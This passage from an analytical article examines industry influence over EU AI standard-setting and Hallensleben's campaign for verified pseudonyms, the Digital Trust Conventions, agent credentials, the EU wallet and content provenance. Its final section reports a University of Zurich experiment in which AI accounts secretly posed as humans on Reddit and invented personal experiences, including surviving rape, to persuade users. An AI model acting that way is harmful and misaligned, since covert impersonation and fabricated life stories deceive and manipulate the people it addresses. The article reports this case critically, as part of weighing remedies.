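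Headcounts also don't show how voting works. National delegations vote on the drafts, but the trade union, consumer, environmental and small-business groups that the EU funds to take part cannot. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One unnamed expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations.

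Hallensleben conceded much of this. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can", and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. He had already written in the 2025 paper that full-time standards experts find it easier "to advance the agenda of their employer". He also wrote that a committee's chair and secretary have a duty to bring in missing groups. JTC 21 has a task group for this, which reviews the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

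Hallensleben seems to think industry should stay involved. At the Sifted panel he urged founders to take "an active role" in shaping standards and making them practical. He wants to bring more people in and keep going until they agree. But a near-unanimity rule also lets a large company hold out against a strict requirement, and a large company usually has more time to do so than a charity.

"Self-regulation" is still only partly the right word, because elected lawmakers set the requirements and the European Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet them. The Commission told the EU's ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers and that its staff will assess the finished standards. It added that it may not interfere with their technical content as long as they meet the legal requirements. It can therefore reject a weak standard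 but not rewrite it, and after so many missed deadlines a rejection would cause another damaging delay.

In autumn 2024 Hallensleben published a dashboard of the committee's work, a step he called "highly unusual". The dashboard showed the projects but did not show who was behind them. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer, and the Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the ombudsman in July 2025. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration, but two days later *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

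In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should oversee the rules for politically contested digital products, in the form of "common specifications". This fits Hallensleben's view that acceptable risk is a political question. The Commission would still need industry's technical knowledge, and companies would lobby it as they did over the AI Act. A smaller step, which Corporate Europe Observatory has requested, would be to publish each expert's employer and make consultants name their clients.

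## The campaign for digital trust, 2022 to December 2026

While the AI Act's standards ran late, Hallensleben made the case for verified pseudonyms to governments, start-ups and researchers. Most of the public record of this campaign is programmes and announcements, which show what he and his partners put on the agenda but seldom what he said on stage.

### From a conference room to a global competition

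On 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hallensleben was due to speak at an OECD session. Its subject, according to the OECD's *Trust in the digital space*, was the "automated production of complex digital content and fake online human behaviour" and how to counter it. The other speakers listed in the programme, the OECD's *Digital Ministerial*, were Markus Jaeger, also of the VDE; Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI; and Robert Kroplewski, a Polish government representative.

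*Rebuilding digital trust in the age of AI*, a 2025 OECD blog post, says the ministerial meeting dedicated a session to the topic, which then led to a coalition for a "Global Challenge". ITAC, which represents the internet's technical community at the OECD, organised the session on a day for outside groups, so it was less official than the post suggests. The ministers' own programme, set out in the OECD's *Public session*, began afterwards, on 14 December.

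KI Park, a German AI association that Hallensleben advises on digital trust, first held a smaller contest, the Digital Trust Challenge, in May 2023. KI Park was looking for innovators who would restore trust by fighting fake news, bots and trolls, according to its *Challenge*. Five finalists pitched to a jury from the VDE, KI Park, the publisher Springer and two other firms, and the jury chose Factiverse.

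Factiverse is a Norwegian company whose software identifies factual claims in a text and looks for sources that support or contradict them. Hallensleben's working group had proposed a different remedy a year earlier. The group had objected that fact-checking takes too much human effort to keep up with automated output, an objection that software like this weakens. But the software can't tell whether 500 hotel reviews come from 500 guests or from one operator, because a search can't verify details of a guest's stay, such as whether the breakfast was cold. Verified pseudonyms would help with the reviews but do little about a false claim from a real person. KI Park does not name the jurors, so it is unclear whether Hallensleben had any part in the choice.

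The Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI was much more ambitious. The OECD designed it with the VDE and AI Commons, a non-profit, and worked with UNESCO, the Inter-American Development Bank and others. The OECD's flyer of the same name (2023) describes three cycles over 24 months. Teams would submit ideas for technology or policy. A jury would choose the best teams to receive resources to build prototypes, and the best of those to run pilots with governments or other organisations.

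The OECD's *Call for Partners* promised "tangible evidence about what works and what doesn't". The 2022 proposal had no such evidence because the working group had compared remedies only by argument. A pilot could have shown, for instance, how many people abandon a registration form that asks for a digital identity.

The Challenge moved slowly. Its organisers were still looking for sponsors and prize money in 2023, and AI Commons' *Trust in the age of Generative AI* dates the announcement to 2024. In November 2025, well over two years after the flyer, the organisers of a convention in Montreal planned to preview the "next phase". None of these descriptions mentions a prototype, a pilot or a winner.

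AI Commons is also seeking partners for a "Global Trust Challenge" on a different subject. Its *What would an AI system have to demonstrate to be trusted?* proposes evidence standards and model contract terms for AI in six sectors, including healthcare and journalism. These proposals are closer to Hallensleben's argument about AI products than to his argument about fakes. AI Commons does not explain how the two challenges are related.

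### The Digital Trust Conventions

Hallensleben also initiated the Digital Trust Convention and is its Programme Chair. The first convention took place at the OECD in Paris on 15 November 2024. *The Digital Trust Convention*, the OECD's page on the series, lists the aims as establishing trust in people and information, reliably recognising real human beings online, and ensuring that every citizen or consumer "has a fair chance to be heard". The last aim is close to the working group's slogan, "One Person, One Voice".

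Hallensleben's keynote that day was called "The three questions we need to answer", which probably referred to the three aims. He also moderated a panel on actions, institutions and resources. The philosopher Andreas Kaminski, whose work had shaped the 2022 report's chapter on trust, spoke on the foundations of digital trust. Other speakers, including a product manager from the hotel review site Holidaycheck, had practical experience of fakes.

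The OECD's page overstates the result of the 2024 convention in claiming that it "validated the analysis" that AI-generated content and automation could undermine public debate, transparent markets and people's control over their own choices. A day of talks can show that experts share a worry, but not how large the problem is, and one panel was still discussing its "type and scale". A more solid result was a network of organisations. The convention's eight co-hosts included the OECD, the VDE, the Partnership on AI and the Bertelsmann Stiftung.

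The second convention was held on 6 and 7 November 2025 at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Mila's *Digital Trust Convention 2025* repeats the three earlier questions, with the added condition that recognising humans must not compromise privacy. It adds a question about which incentives and commercial models would favour "constructive, compassionate and consensus-building discourse". The list of threats, which had covered bots and fakes, now also included "slop" (low-quality AI content made in bulk) and the hijacking of human attention.

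This was a change of diagnosis. In 2022 the working group had mostly blamed fabricated people and content, and verifying identity is a sensible remedy for those. It does not change a platform's incentives, however. If a platform earns more when its users are angry, it will promote angry posts from verified humans as readily as from bots. Hallensleben had objected to feeds designed to steer masses of users as early as 2022, but this concern was now central to the programme.

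It also requires somebody to decide what counts as "constructive" discussion before rewarding it. That is difficult because a campaigner with a justified grievance may not be trying to build consensus. The pseudonym proposal largely avoided this problem, since a platform can check that an account belongs to one person without judging what the person writes.

The Montreal schedule covered symptoms and causes on the first afternoon and "levers of change" on the second day, and ended with participants suggesting elements for a "Montreal Manifesto". The resulting document is called the Montreal Memorandum. The OECD describes it as setting out a "shared direction and vision" on which the community had converged. The OECD's description includes no specific commitment and no list of signatories, so it would be hard to hold anyone to such a broad vision.

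The organisers set the third convention for 4 December 2026, back at the OECD in Paris, and wanted it to produce "commitments and working coalitions that outlast the event itself". The agenda kept privacy-protecting identities for individuals and added digital credentials for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf). It also covered human agency, incentives for creating shared knowledge, and how countries can control their own digital systems while keeping them compatible with everyone else's.

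The convention lists only four co-hosts for 2026: KI Park, Mila, the World Privacy Forum and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The VDE, the Partnership on AI and the Bertelsmann Stiftung are no longer listed. Hallensleben now appears as co-founder of the Centre for a Positive Digital Future, whose name echoes the convention's hope for a "courageous, positive, even joyful digital future".

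### Credentials for software

AI agents complicate the 2022 scheme, which sorted accounts by whether a verified person stood behind them. An agent that books a train or posts a review for its owner, and openly identifies itself as software, is neither a person nor a bot posing as one, so it has no obvious place in the scheme.

A limit of one credential per agent would mean little, unlike one per person, because anyone can copy a program a thousand times. An agent's credential would instead have to prove who answers for the agent and what that person has allowed it to do. If someone sends 100 agents to a review site, the site can count them as one reviewer only if all 100 credentials lead back to the same owner, and it can protect the owner's privacy only if they lead to a pseudonym instead of a name. Credentials for agents would therefore work best on top of something like authentic pseudonyms.

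They would not catch people who hide their use of agents. An owner could let an agent post through their own verified account, and the platform would receive a valid human credential. Manipulators, unlike honest users, would have little reason to label their agents.

### What the EU wallet provides

The working group had wanted governments to build the infrastructure, and EU governments are now building part of it. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet must let people create pseudonyms, and a service must accept a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the user.

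These are not authentic pseudonyms, however. The Commission's technical rules of late 2024 base them on WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys. When someone registers with a website, their device creates a new random pair of cryptographic keys for that site. Two sites cannot match the keys, so the pseudonym protects privacy well. But if the same person registers again, the device can create another pair, and the site treats them as a new user. The German identity card, by contrast, always gives the same site the same pseudonym.

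The wallet therefore provides the privacy protection in the 2022 proposal but not the limit of one per person. A site could enforce the limit by also asking for verified identity data and refusing duplicates, but then it would know who the user was. Very large platforms that require a login must accept the wallet, but only at the user's request, so operators of fake accounts can register without one.

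The EU also signed a memorandum with Canada on digital credentials and trust services in December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025). This agreement between governments is separate from the convention's Montreal Memorandum. Shared standards would matter for authentic pseudonyms, because many bots could still operate on a global platform that can verify only Europeans.

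### Personhood credentials

A separate group of researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and elsewhere proposed a very similar design in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Each issuer gives a person only one credential. As with authentic pseudonyms, nobody can trace the holder's activity back to them, even if the issuer and the services work together.

The main difference is who runs the system. Hallensleben's group looked to governments, while Adler and colleagues allowed for several issuers, public or private, so that no single body could decide who counts as a person online. This loosens the limit on credentials per person, since someone who qualifies with three issuers could hold three. The looser limit still stops one operator from creating thousands of accounts alone, and it may be an acceptable trade-off where people have good reason to fear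 their government.

Neither design prevents people from selling access to a credential, and there is some evidence that people do this. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each human one account. Participants around the world had to solve puzzles at the same moment, so that nobody could take the test twice. The puzzles were meant to be hard for software, but organisers paid real people to take part and then controlled their accounts. Idena's cryptocurrency rewards made this unusually attractive, and a national identity card is riskier to lend. The study still suggests that credential systems need to guard against renting more than forgery.

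### Provenance

Tools for tracing content have also advanced since the working group asked for standards in 2022. C2PA, a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded, publishes a technical standard for Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how the content was made and edited to the file. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the two no longer match. The standard provides a way to record later changes to a picture, a problem the group's report had left open.

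The record is easy to lose, though. Screenshots don't include it, and some platforms strip it from uploaded files. Adoption is also uneven. According to an article from EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, a report found that watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials "remain limited beyond some large firms".

The AI Act instead requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this. Such marks help when everyone follows the rules, but a forger can use a model that adds none, so a missing mark does not show that a picture is real. Hallensleben's approach of authenticating genuine content works better against forgers because it does not depend on their cooperation. Its drawback is that genuine photographs without credentials start to look suspicious.

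### Has the predicted harm arrived?

The 2022 forecast was that convincing fake people would distort public debate and markets. Experiments have since shown that AI can change people's minds in conversation. But the working group worried about thousands of accounts making a fringe opinion look popular or leaving people unsure whom to believe, and a study of one person talking to one chatbot can't measure either effect.

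The closest real case is an experiment on Reddit. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, and some falsely claimed personal experiences, including surviving rape. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. The comparison was not randomised, and users of this forum say they are open to persuasion, so the figure would probably be lower elsewhere. But the accounts went unnoticed for months, until the researchers told the moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025.

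This supports the group's prediction that software could pass as human in ordinary online discussion, but it raises doubts about the remedy of authentic pseudonyms. A team of three would have been limited to three accounts, but could still have posted 1,000 comments in four months at about three a day each. The invented life stories would have appeared under verified accounts, which might have made some readers more likely to believe them.
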